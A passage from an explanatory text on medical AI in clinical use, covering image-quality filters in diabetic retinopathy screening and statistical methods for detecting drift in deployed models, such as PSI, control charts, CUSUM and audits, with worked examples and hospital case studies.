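The software's accuracy keeps rising as it answers fewer scans, but patients do best in the middle row, where it withholds only the worst 150. Withholding those helps because clinicians make fewer errors on them than the software does. Withholding the next 250 does harm because clinicians get 10% of them wrong, compared with 8% for the software, and have 250 more scans to read. So the developer needs to know how well clinicians read the withheld scans, which the software's accuracy doesn't show. The quality score must also predict errors. If it ranked scans at random, the software would answer fewer cases with no gain in accuracy.

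### Retinal screening in Thailand

A well-known field study showed how much trouble a strict filter can cause outside the laboratory. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) followed a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy in 11 Thai clinics. Over eight months, they regularly visited the clinics and watched and interviewed the nurses who screened patients' eyes. The study was observational and its lead researcher worked for Google, but its main findings were unfavorable to the company.

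Developers trained the system on high-quality eye photographs and set it to reject poor ones. Nurses in busy clinics often took their pictures in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that blur or dark areas might hide parts of the eye that the system must analyze. A clinician used to the local equipment may still be able to interpret such a picture, and she notes that these disagreements with the system can frustrate staff.

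Under the original protocol, every patient with an ungradable image received a referral to an eye specialist. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that for some, this meant another day off work or a journey they could not easily make. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which limited how many patients a clinic could screen in a day. But when the system did find disease, nurses could refer the patient immediately and with more confidence.

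During the study, the researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's records and referred patients only when necessary. Fewer patients then had to travel unnecessarily, although the software and its threshold did not change.

In a later study at nine Thai sites, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022), retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The system did about as well as the specialists. Of the patients it flagged, 79.2% had the disease, compared with 75.6% of those the specialists flagged. However, the study excluded patients if either eye could not be photographed, and according to *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, the share of images rejected in the study was between 8% and 39%.

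### How often deployed tools reject images now

Rejection rates still vary widely. Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reviewed studies of retinal AI in clinical use and found ungradable rates from 3% to 24%. In another study, the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. These figures are hard to compare because clinics differ in whether they dilate pupils, and researchers differ in whether they count images, eyes or patients.

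A low rejection rate can mean that the software is missing poor images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports on 686 eyes photographed at a community health centre in Moga, India. Trained human graders judged 50 of the eyes ungradable because they could not see enough to decide, and 21 of those eyes had cataracts. The AI rejected only four eyes, all among those 50 and none with a cataract, so its specificity for gradability was 8%. It gave a result for the other 46.

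The same tool found retinopathy in 124 eyes, while the human graders who set the reference standard found it in 189. The lenient filter can't explain that shortfall, because the graders did not diagnose the eyes they had rejected. The tool missed disease in eyes whose images people could see clearly, and no check on image quality would have revealed those misses.

Clinics can reduce rejections without changing the threshold. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* (2025) attributes lower ungradable rates in the second Thai study to immediate feedback to the camera operator, and lower rates in hospital clinics elsewhere to a policy of dilating pupils. The hospital study took place at one centre that changed other procedures at the same time, so dilation may not account for the whole reduction.

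### When a filter makes a device look better than it is

Rejecting images also distorts the accuracy figures that manufacturers publish. FDA's draft guidance warns that cases a filter labels "low quality" may be difficult ones. In its example, two phone-based devices detect skin disease with identical diagnostic models, but device A filters images more aggressively than device B. A will appear more accurate only because its filter rejects many of the hard cases.

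Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. It is easy to see in 800 of them, and the model detects 95% of these cases. It is hard to see in the other 200, and the model detects 50%. Without a filter, the model finds 760 + 100 = 860 patients, a sensitivity of 86%.

If a filter drops 150 of the hard cases, the model still finds 760 of the easy cases, plus 25 of the 50 hard ones that remain. The manufacturer divides 785 by the 850 patients who received a result and reports a sensitivity of 92.4%, more than six points higher than without the filter. But 1,000 people had the disease. If nobody follows up the 150 dropped patients, the device has found 785 of the 1,000, or 78.5%, which is 75 fewer people than it found without the filter.

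Statisticians describe such data as "missing not at random", because the reason a case is missing is related to the answer. This is plausible in eye screening, since diabetes makes cataracts more likely, and Tran and colleagues list six studies in which cataracts or other cloudiness spoiled the images. FDA recommends that manufacturers report the share of cases the filter drops and recalculate performance as if the model had got all of them wrong, which is the worst case. This calculation gives the 78.5%. FDA also recommends that they check the dropped cases for signs that the filter is removing difficult patients.

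Many published results lack this information. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, name missing data on ungradable images as a major limitation of the studies they pooled. They also cite a review of work in poorer countries in which nearly 31 studies had left ungradable images out of their results. Newer studies still do this, such as *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), which assessed the detection of referable disease among participants in Liberia with gradable cases. Leaving out ungradable images is legitimate when measuring how well a model interprets good images, but a clinic needs to know what happens to everyone it tries to photograph.

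What happens to patients affected by the filter depends on the follow-up. In the worked example, a good second step could recover anything they lost because of the filter.

| What happens to the 150 dropped patients | Found among them | Sensitivity for all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 78.5% |
| A repeat gives 100 usable images, but the disease is still hard to see (50% detected) | 50 | 83.5% |
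| A repeat gives 100 usable images, and the disease is now easy to see (95% detected) | 95 | 88.0% |
| Everyone gets a referral, 60% attend, and the specialist finds the disease in all who do | 90 | 87.5% |
| A specialist reviews every dropped image and detects 80% | 120 | 90.5% |

Without the filter, the model would have found 75 of these 150 patients, so the filter helps people with the disease only if follow-up finds more than 75. Repeating the photograph achieves this when the camera shook, but not when the signs of disease are faint. Referral works only if enough patients make the journey.

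Follow-up also burdens people without the disease. Suppose the same programme screens 9,000 of them and the filter rejects 5%, or 450. Automatic referral would send 600 people to a specialist, only 150 of whom would have the disease. The Thai researchers' revised protocol, in which a specialist first looks at the rejected image and the patient's records, would spare many of the 450 the trip. But the specialist will sometimes overlook disease in a bad photograph, as happens with 30 of the 150 in the last row of the table.

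## How can monitoring detect a change across many cases?

Input-quality checks cover one case at a time. To detect a change across many cases, the hospital team has to choose something to count, work out what count to expect, and decide how far the actual count can differ from it by chance before someone needs to investigate.

### What a hospital can count without the true answers

The simplest measure is how often a tool runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms that Mayo Clinic built and uses in its radiology practice. Together the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week, and the team gets a weekly email with the number of runs for each.

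For two of the tools, the number fell to zero. One traces bundles of nerve fibres on brain scans. Someone had changed the text that the scanner attaches to this type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised the scans. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and a change in the clinic's computer systems had stopped images from reaching it. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting for them.

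The program should also count missing data. Suppose that 60% of patients on the invented ward normally have no recent lactate result. After the laboratory link fails, that share climbs towards 100%. As with the presence check, the program must count missing values before the pipeline fills them in.

A monitoring program can track the average or spread of the values that do arrive, or the share of patients in each band. Images also carry metadata, such as the scanner model and slice thickness. Mayo's software sends an alert when a scanner model appears for the first time or a measurement falls outside the range seen before.

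Metadata helped the Mayo team explain why an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing. Each failure looked like a special case until the team compared a year of failures. Most came from new photon-counting CT scanners, and the cause was the very large images and thin slices that these scanners often produce. Whenever the algorithm failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. The monthly failure rate had climbed through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%, presumably because it included earlier months with fewer failures.

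Metadata does not describe the picture itself. For that, a program can track a neural network's numerical summary of the image, called an embedding.

A program can also monitor the model's outputs, such as the share of scans it flags or the average risk it displays. Guan and colleagues add the model's confidence and the stability of its predictions. But the average can stay steady when two changes cancel out, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) points out for the models that banks use to score borrowers. On the invented ward, older patients might raise the average sepsis risk while a new reagent lowers it by making lactate readings too low.

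Finally, a hospital can count how often users accept or override the results. Radiologists at Mayo can accept the results of four algorithms, reject them or send them back for correction. These counts need interpretation too. One week, a surge of responses to a tool that measures body composition came from one new user who was clicking on the wrong tool's results. Radiologists can also use a result without clicking anything.

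If nobody reads the scans after the AI, there is no way to count how often human readers disagree with it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

### This month against a reference period

Most methods compare two sets of cases, a reference window from a period when the tool worked acceptably and a current window of recent cases. In Guan and colleagues' notation, the program raises a signal when

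δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε,

where P_ref and P_cur are the distributions in the two windows, δ is some measure of the distance between them, and ε is the control limit.

The choice of windows matters as much as the choice of δ. If the reference is always last month, a slow change can go undetected for years because each month resembles the one before. The gradual loss of amiodarone reminders in Boston could have been missed this way. A fixed reference avoids this problem, but January data will differ from a July reference because of influenza, even without a fault. A long current window makes the figures steadier but delays detection, because a fault that began yesterday affects only a thirtieth of the data in a 30-day window.

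A popular choice for δ is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from banking. The user divides a variable into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where qᵢ is the share of cases in group i in the reference window, pᵢ is the share in the current window, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the hospital with the new geriatric unit compares its patients' ages.

| Age | Reference | Current | Contribution to PSI |
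| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| 50 to 69 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| 70 and over | 30% | 45% | 0.061 |

The total is about 0.11. Every group that grows or shrinks contributes a positive amount, so changes cannot cancel out. If the oldest group grew to 55% and the others shrank to 15% and 30%, the PSI would be 0.28.

By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for some investigation, and a value above 0.25 signals a substantial change. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who used them in an example without formulating a statistical hypothesis. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people apply them without considering how often they give false warnings or miss real changes.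 *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, instead calls a change significant above 0.2, also as a rule of thumb. The 0.25 threshold is therefore a convention from lending, and exceeding it doesn't show how far a medical model's accuracy has fallen.

The same limit also behaves differently in small and large hospitals. Even if nothing has changed, two samples of patients will differ by chance, and the PSI will average roughly

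(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m),

where B is the number of groups and n and m are the numbers of patients in the two windows. With ten equal groups, a very large reference window and 100 current patients, that average is 0.09. The PSI would exceed 0.10 in about a third of weeks with no real change. With 50 patients a week, it would exceed even 0.25 in roughly one week in five.

With 10,000 patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of only 0.0009. A PSI of 0.05 would then be overwhelming evidence of some change, yet by convention it requires no action. Potgieter and colleagues criticise the index on both grounds and propose a measure whose limit depends on the sample size and the number of groups. The user also has to state how large a difference is tolerable, which the fixed limits do not specify.

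Empty groups cause another problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The version of the formula that Potgieter and colleagues give leaves out any group with no current cases. In the invented ward, the two groups are "lactate missing" and "lactate present". If the missing share rises from 60% to 100%, the only remaining term is 0.4 × ln(1/0.6), so the PSI is 0.20, which is still below 0.25 even though every lactate result has disappeared. A program that replaces the zero with 0.0001 would give about 3.5 for the same event. Anyone who uses the index to watch for missing data should find out which version their program uses.

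### Statistical tests and the size of the sample

A two-sample test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both windows came from the same population. By custom, people treat a p-value below 0.05 as a signal. The Mayo team uses both the chi-square test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The chi-square test, the usual choice for categories such as scanner model, compares the observed counts with the expected ones. For a continuous measurement such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the value for which the share of patients below it differs most between the windows.

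These tests become more sensitive as the windows grow. With 200 patients in each window, the share of men has to rise from 50% to about 60% before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20,000 in each, a rise from 50% to 51% is enough. The tests can therefore flag trivial changes at a busy hospital and miss large ones at a small clinic. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of machine-learning monitoring, reports that such tests alert too often unless people who know the setting define what is normal.

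du Pisanie and colleagues conclude that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically and that p-values are doubtful in very large samples. They suggest measuring the size of the change as well, for instance by how much the two distributions overlap. In the age example the overlap is 20 + 35 + 30 = 85%, a figure that a ward manager can understand and that doesn't automatically grow more alarming as more patients arrive.

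Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If a sepsis model has 100 inputs and each is tested weekly at the 0.05 level, about five will trigger a signal each week even when nothing is wrong.

Testing each input separately also misses changes in how inputs vary together. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for describing changes in data, warns of this problem. Suppose a software fault attaches every lactate result to the wrong patient. The hospital still has the same set of lactate values, so their average, spread and PSI don't change, but the model's scores become much less reliable. To catch the mix-up, a program would have to check, for example, whether high lactates still tend to occur in patients with low blood pressure.

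Some tests, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compare many variables at once. Maximum mean discrepancy transforms each case into a long list of numbers, averages these lists within each window, and measures the distance between the two averages. If the transformation includes combinations of inputs, the test can detect a change in how they vary together. Researchers often use it on image embeddings. The test doesn't show which input changed, so somebody has to look for the cause.

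### Control charts

A control chart plots a statistic over time against its control limits. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes it as a method from manufacturing for spotting "special-cause" variation, which has a particular cause beyond the usual ups and downs.

Suppose a tool normally flags 10% of chest X-rays and a clinic takes 50 a week. The usual limits lie three standard errors on either side of the expected rate:

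10% ± 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 50) = 10% ± 12.7%

The upper limit is therefore 22.7%. If a fault doubles the odds of a positive result, the tool will flag about 18% of scans, which is within the limits. The clinic could see several weeks of raised figures without a signal, because the chart tests each week separately.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small pieces of evidence instead. It updates a running score S after every case:

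S = max(0, S + W), with W = ln(Rʸ / (1 − p + Rp))

Here y is 1 if the tool's output is positive and 0 if it is negative, p is the expected probability of a positive output, and R is the change in the odds that the chart should detect. The chart signals when S reaches the control limit.

The formula for W compares the probability of an output under two explanations. If nothing has changed, a positive output has probability p. If the odds have been multiplied by R, its probability is Rp / (1 − p + Rp). Dividing the second probability by the first gives R / (1 − p + Rp), which is how many times as probable a positive output is if the odds have changed. The same division for a negative output gives 1 / (1 − p + Rp). Taking logarithms lets the chart add the evidence from successive cases rather than multiply it.

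With p = 0.10 and R = 2, the denominator is 1.1. A positive output adds ln(2/1.1) = 0.598, and a negative one subtracts ln(1.1) = 0.095. A short run might look like this.

| Case | Output | S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Negative | 0 (it cannot fall below zero) |
| 2 | Positive | 0.598 |
| 3 | Negative | 0.503 |
| 4 | Negative | 0.407 |
| 5 | Positive | 1.005 |
| 6 | Negative | 0.910 |

Seven negatives cancel the rise in S from one positive. At the normal rate, there are nine negatives for every positive, so S keeps returning to zero. After the odds of a positive double, there are only four and a half negatives for every positive, and S tends to climb.

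| Per 100 cases | Before the change | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive outputs | 10 | 18.2 |
| They add | 5.98 | 10.87 |
| Negative outputs subtract | 8.58 | 7.80 |
| Average drift | −2.60 | +3.07 |

For a control limit of 3, a rough estimate of the delay is the limit divided by the drift per case, 3 / 0.0307, or about 98 cases. The true average is shorter, about 75 cases if S starts at zero, because the floor limits how far chance dips can set S back. A clinic with 50 scans a week would typically get its signal in the second week, while one with ten a week would wait almost two months.

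Because of the same floor, the monitoring will eventually give a false warning by chance even if the tool has not changed. With these settings, this happens on average about once every 830 cases, or every four months at 50 scans a week. A higher limit would make false warnings rarer but would also delay detection of a real change.

To detect a tool that has started to miss findings, the clinic needs a second chart with R = 0.5. On this chart, a negative output adds 0.051 to S and a positive one subtracts 0.642. If the odds of a positive output halve, S rises by only 0.0148 per case, and the crude estimate of the delay is about 200 cases, twice as long as on the first chart. The delay is long because positives are already uncommon, so it takes many cases to be sure that some are missing.

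The expected probability p can also differ from patient to patient, which makes the chart "risk-adjusted". Suppose the tool normally reports an enlarged heart in 2% of young adults and 30% of people over 80. A positive output then adds 0.67 for a young adult but only 0.43 for an 80-year-old. Without this adjustment, opening a geriatric unit could push S over the limit even though the tool works as before. The adjustment covers only the characteristics used to calculate p, so a flu outbreak would still raise S if p depended on age alone.

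None of this requires the true answers. If a hospital has them, it can set y to 1 for each error, and the chart then tracks the tool's error rate directly.

### A trial run at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, September 2026) combined several of these methods. The researchers installed a monitoring platform at two NHS trusts to track two commercial tools that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. "Federated" means that each hospital analyses its own images and sends only summary figures to a shared dashboard. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

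The team simulated the deployment by running the tools on existing X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, so no patient's care depended on the results. They chose the X-rays to represent particular groups, such as images with artefacts, rather than using the hospitals' usual mix. Results for a new image took an average of 20 seconds to reach the dashboard.

To monitor the inputs, the software condensed each image into an embedding, reduced that to 27 numbers, and measured how far each image lay from the average with Hotelling's T², which here is the same calculation as the Mahalanobis distance. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays (8.7%) at the first site. That count is a poor measure of image quality, because the researchers derived the threshold from the same X-rays. They drew 1,000 random samples from them, found the value that cut off the most unusual 10% of each sample, and set the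 threshold near the top of those 1,000 values. A threshold set this way will flag slightly under 10% of almost any collection, even one made up entirely of excellent X-rays.

The features that the flagged images shared are more informative. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had true quality problems, but their breakdown covers only 66 of the 78 (85%), and the paper doesn't account for the other 12. Of the 66, 43 had poor positioning, 16 had implants or medical devices, and 12 had artefacts; an image could have more than one problem. The breakdown counts implants and devices as quality problems, although a pacemaker doesn't make an X-ray a poor one. More importantly, the paper doesn't report how many of the 820 images that the software passed had the same problems, so readers can't tell whether the software did better than picking 78 images at random.

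The team monitored the outputs with a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart for each finding that each tool could report. They adjusted for age and sex and looked for a doubling or halving of the odds of a finding being reported. The first tool produced three signals. It reported diffuse shadowing in the upper lungs more often than expected, and calcium in the aortic arch and an unfolded aorta less often. The second tool reported masses in the centre of the chest more often than expected.

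These may be false warnings. Neither manufacturer updated its tool during the study. The researchers used simulations to set each control limit so that an unchanged tool would cross it about 5% of the time, but they did not correct for the number of charts. If the two tools had 40 findings between them, each with one chart for a rise and one for a fall, the 80 charts would produce four signals by chance on average. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance, and that age and sex may not capture every difference between patients.

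The third part of the study tested whether readers became more inclined to agree with the AI. Four readers at each site, two for each tool, judged 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. They could accept the AI's output only if they agreed with all of its findings. At the first site, where the readers were experienced reporting radiographers, agreement began at about 72% and showed no upward trend. At the second, where they were senior trainee radiologists, the odds of agreement rose by about 8% per session, which took agreement from roughly 70% to just over 80%.

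The abstract suggests that this reflects growing automation bias, but the study can't establish that. The readers had no reference standard to compare with, so they may have been correctly learning when to trust the tool. The trainees also did the reviews alongside their clinical work, whereas the radiographers had time set aside. No reader crossed the limits on their individual CUSUM chart. One trainee drifted towards more agreement and another towards less, and with four readers, an average can depend heavily on one person.

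The input and output results come from the first site only, because the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days and the team went to extract the second site's data after that period had passed. Luis and colleagues treat the loss as a finding and recommend longer retention and automatic extraction. In a real deployment, the 30-day limit would also have removed the evidence needed to investigate any fault discovered after a month, as slow faults usually are.

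The study shows that two hospitals could install such a system and run it on real images. The researchers did not test any corrective action or introduce a known fault to see whether the system would find it.

### Experiments with known changes

Other researchers have tested monitoring on known changes. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after Covid-19 arrived in March 2020. They compared the performance over time of a model that looked for 14 abnormalities with the results of tests for changes in the images, in the model's outputs, and in both together.

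The model's average ability to rank patients hardly changed during the first wave of Covid-19. The combined test did detect the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay.

The team then artificially altered the mix of patients, and detection depended heavily on which patients they added. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected increases in inpatients or in people over 65 only when they reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. They first suspected that increases in small groups were easier to detect, but increases in inpatients, the largest class of patient, were easier to detect than increases in outpatients.

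Sample size mattered just as much. With 4,000 images in each window, the test detected a 40% increase in the share of men. With 500, its p-value never fell below 0.1 for any size of change tested. A large radiology provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months, so a method that works on a research archive may be too slow for a small hospital.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) examined what such tests respond to. They applied 30 artificial distortions, such as blur, noise, rotation and altered brightness, to chest X-rays and ran the images through two publicly available models. One monitor tracked a condensed form of each model's embeddings, and the other tracked five of its outputs. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 distorted ones. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output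 monitor in 52%. With undistorted images, each monitor raised false alarms in one or two of 30 tests.

The embedding monitor looks better on those figures, but a second experiment shows why more alarms aren't necessarily more useful. In these models, the last step multiplies the embedding h by a table of weights W and adds a constant b:

outputs = Wh + b

The embedding has 1,024 numbers and the model has only 18 outputs, so many changes to the embedding have no effect on the result. If a change d to the embedding h satisfies Wd = 0, then W(h + d) + b equals Wh + b. Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind. The models' outputs stayed identical to more than 12 decimal places, and the output monitor correctly raised no alarms, but the embedding monitor raised an alarm for all six changes.

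They also did the reverse, altering the embeddings to shift the outputs by a fixed amount. In the two original models, the embedding monitor caught five of six such changes and the output monitor caught three. In an exploratory test with two other models, the embedding monitor missed all six changes. The output monitor caught the four larger ones, all of which made the predicted probabilities less accurate. A shift confined to the few directions that affect the outputs can probably go undetected among the hundreds of other numbers in an embedding.

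The monitor also missed changes because it condensed the embeddings, keeping only the 64 combinations of numbers that varied most in the reference images. When the researchers confined a change to the discarded combinations, the monitor raised no alarm in any of six attempts.

These laboratory results come from distortions produced by software, and a real scanner fault may look quite different. The two original models also fell short of the team's requirement that each rank a patient with an abnormality above one without it at least 75% of the time. They did so 73.3% and 71.4% of the time, and the team disclosed its decision to keep them. The two exploratory models ranked patients slightly better, at 76.5% and 77.2%, and they too triggered embedding alarms when the outputs had not changed.

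A hospital that can run only one monitor must therefore choose between monitoring the images and monitoring the model's outputs. Monitoring the images is more likely to detect a new scanner or a misaligned detector, but it also raises many alarms about changes that don't affect the model's outputs. Monitoring the outputs avoids those alarms, but it can miss a fault that raises some patients' scores and lowers others', because the overall rate of positive results may not change.

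## Does a detected change mean that patients are getting worse results?

In mid-2023, a monitoring program at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, detected a change in one input to a model that predicts hospital admissions. Clalit uses the model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should follow up first. The input was each patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) traces the change to a new testing kit that Clalit had introduced that March. Each patient's old result stayed in use until their next blood test, so the distribution of results kept shifting for 18 months.

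The team then ran the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, once with the shifted LDH values and once with corrected ones. By the end, the two sets of predictions differed by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. A difference that small affects a patient's care only if it changes her place in the queue for a nurse.

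Noori and colleagues point out that the same drift in a more important input could have mattered more. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, the change in a patient's log-odds is the input's weight times the size of the shift. Suppose a new kit raises every result by half a standard deviation. A 12% risk becomes 12.1% if the input's weight is 0.02 per standard deviation, and 15.5% if the weight is 0.6. Clalit's model combines 48 inputs through decision trees, so it has no single weight for LDH, but an input that the trees rarely use still cannot change the score much.

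Nobody checked either set of scores against actual admissions, so the comparison shows how far the scores moved but not whether they became less accurate. It therefore doesn't establish the paper's interpretation that monitoring caught a change that would otherwise have degraded the model.

### A harmless change and a hidden one

A hypothetical model assigns a 4% risk of sepsis to every patient under 70 and a 20% risk to every patient 70 or older. Both figures were accurate at validation.

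| Per 1,000 patients | Under 70 | 70 and over | Cases predicted | Cases that occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At validation | 700 | 300 | 88 | 88 |
| After a geriatric unit opens | 500 | 500 | 120 | 120 |
| After better infection control halves the risk | 700 | 300 | 88 | 44 |

When the geriatric unit opens, the population stability index for age reaches 0.17, which is high enough by convention to warrant some investigation, but the predictions are as accurate as before. After infection control improves, the index is zero, but the model predicts twice as many cases as occur. No test on the inputs could detect this second change, which is an example of concept drift.

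Misreading the harmless change can also do damage. A manager who sees the sepsis rate rise from 8.8% to 12% might conclude that sepsis has become more common at every age and ask an engineer to multiply every patient's predicted odds by 1.41. The model would then predict 158 cases where 120 occur. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, cites research by Roschewitz and colleagues in which confusing a change in the mix of patients with a change in disease frequency made calibration worse.

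Some researchers try to pick out the harmful changes without waiting for true answers. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Its monitoring program detected changes in demographics, admission sources and important laboratory tests, and the model performed better during the pandemic when it was updated in response. The pathology review gives the improvement as 0.44 in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient with the condition above one without it. That figure is hard to believe, because the maximum AUC is 1, so the old model could have scored at most 0.56, and guessing scores 0.5. Even a real improvement wouldn't prove that every change that prompted the update was harmful.

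### Comparing predictions with what happened

The direct approach is to measure the model's performance again, but the answer depends on which measure is used. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines the US Veterans Health Administration model whose positive predictive value had declined. The model estimates each veteran's risk of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. The researchers applied it to about 5.5 million veterans a year and treated the top 10% of scores as high-risk.

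| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average predicted risk | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Veterans who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The model's AUC stayed stable while its calibration got worse, so a team that tracked only discrimination would have missed the decline. The average prediction was almost exactly right at first and about a quarter too high by the end. Kolla and colleagues also found the model miscalibrated for the veterans with the highest predicted risks, for whom decisions matter most.

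Nearly all of the fall in positive predictive value occurred because events became rarer, and the model was still picking out high-risk veterans about as well as before. It flags 10% of veterans however many of them fall ill. If it still finds 48.4% of events and events occur in only 2.97% of veterans, its positive predictive value has to be about 0.484 × 2.97 / 10, or 14.4%. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the researchers found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018 and most of the change came with the pandemic, when quarantine may have kept people out of hospital. They also retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most or weighed most heavily, and the drift did not shrink.

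The study did not measure whether any veteran received worse care. It did look at a quality indicator, the share of high-risk veterans who see a palliative care team. That share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But false positives rose from 81.6% to 85.7% of the high-risk group, so the indicator increasingly described people who were not about to be admitted or die.

Outcomes also take time to confirm. The veterans' take 90 days and Clalit's take a full year, so complete results for patients scored just after the LDH kit changed would have arrived in spring 2024. Counting early distorts the results, because after one month a team knows which patients have already gone into hospital but can't yet confirm that any have stayed out for the full period. It therefore has to compare groups with equal follow-up. Noori and colleagues add that some outcomes are recorded only in another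 organisation's system.

An average can hide a model's failures on some patients. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues logged every prediction of BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation in intensive care. In the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model seems to have used a recent test partly as a sign that doctors were worried, so the predicted risk fell as the results aged. An earlier test by the developers had found only a minor effect, but it left out times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem arises.

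Dividing patients into groups can make results less reliable, though, because each group has fewer patients. The Bern team also tracked the gap in AUC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. The running score briefly rose to 0.231, just over its limit of 0.225, and then fell back. Noori and colleagues attributed this to the small number of patients in each period.

### How many cases an audit needs

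If outcomes don't arrive on their own, the hospital can ask experts to establish the true answer for a random sample of cases. To find out whether sensitivity has fallen from p₀ to p₁, with a 5% risk of a false warning and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the auditors need roughly

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

patients who have the condition. For the tool that found 90 of every 100 brain bleeds at validation and now finds 78, n is about 50. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, that means reading 500 scans. A fall to 85 would take about 250 bleeds, or 2,500 scans. The radiologist who sees ten bleeds a month would need five months of cases for the larger fall and two years for the smaller one.

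Auditors can save effort by reading a larger share of flagged scans than unflagged ones, provided they correct for the difference. Suppose the tool flags 100 of 1,000 scans. The auditors read all 100 and confirm 60 bleeds, then read 100 of the 900 unflagged scans and find two more. Because they read only one in nine of the unflagged scans, those two represent an estimated 18 missed bleeds, so the estimated sensitivity is 60/78, or 77%. Without the correction it would be 60/62, or 97%. But the corrected estimate depends on just two missed bleeds, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 96%. Dolin and colleagues recommend getting more from the same number of expert readings through active labelling, which means choosing the cases whose answers would be most informative.

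### Checking the results again and again

Each time a team tests its results, it has another chance of a false warning. If it tests all the data collected so far at the 0.05 level every month, the probability of at least one false warning is about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. Some sequential methods prevent this increase by limiting the probability of a false warning across all the tests.

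For the brain-bleed tool, such a test can keep a running ratio that starts at 1. Every missed bleed multiplies the ratio by 0.22/0.10, or 2.2, because a miss is 2.2 times as likely at a sensitivity of 78% as at 90%. Every bleed found multiplies it by 0.78/0.90, or 0.87. The team raises a warning if the ratio reaches 20. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20. By the same logic, if sensitivity is still 90% or better, the chance of a false warning is at most 5%, however often the team checks the ratio. If sensitivity has been 78% since monitoring began, the warning comes after 50-odd bleeds on average.

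The drawback of this guarantee is slower detection after a long period of good performance. Unlike a CUSUM score, the ratio has no floor, so it keeps shrinking while the tool works well. If the tool performs normally for 500 bleeds and then deteriorates, the ratio would need about 450 more bleeds to recover and reach 20. The team therefore has to restart the test from time to time, and each restart brings a new 5% risk of a false alarm.

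### When a good warning counts as a mistake

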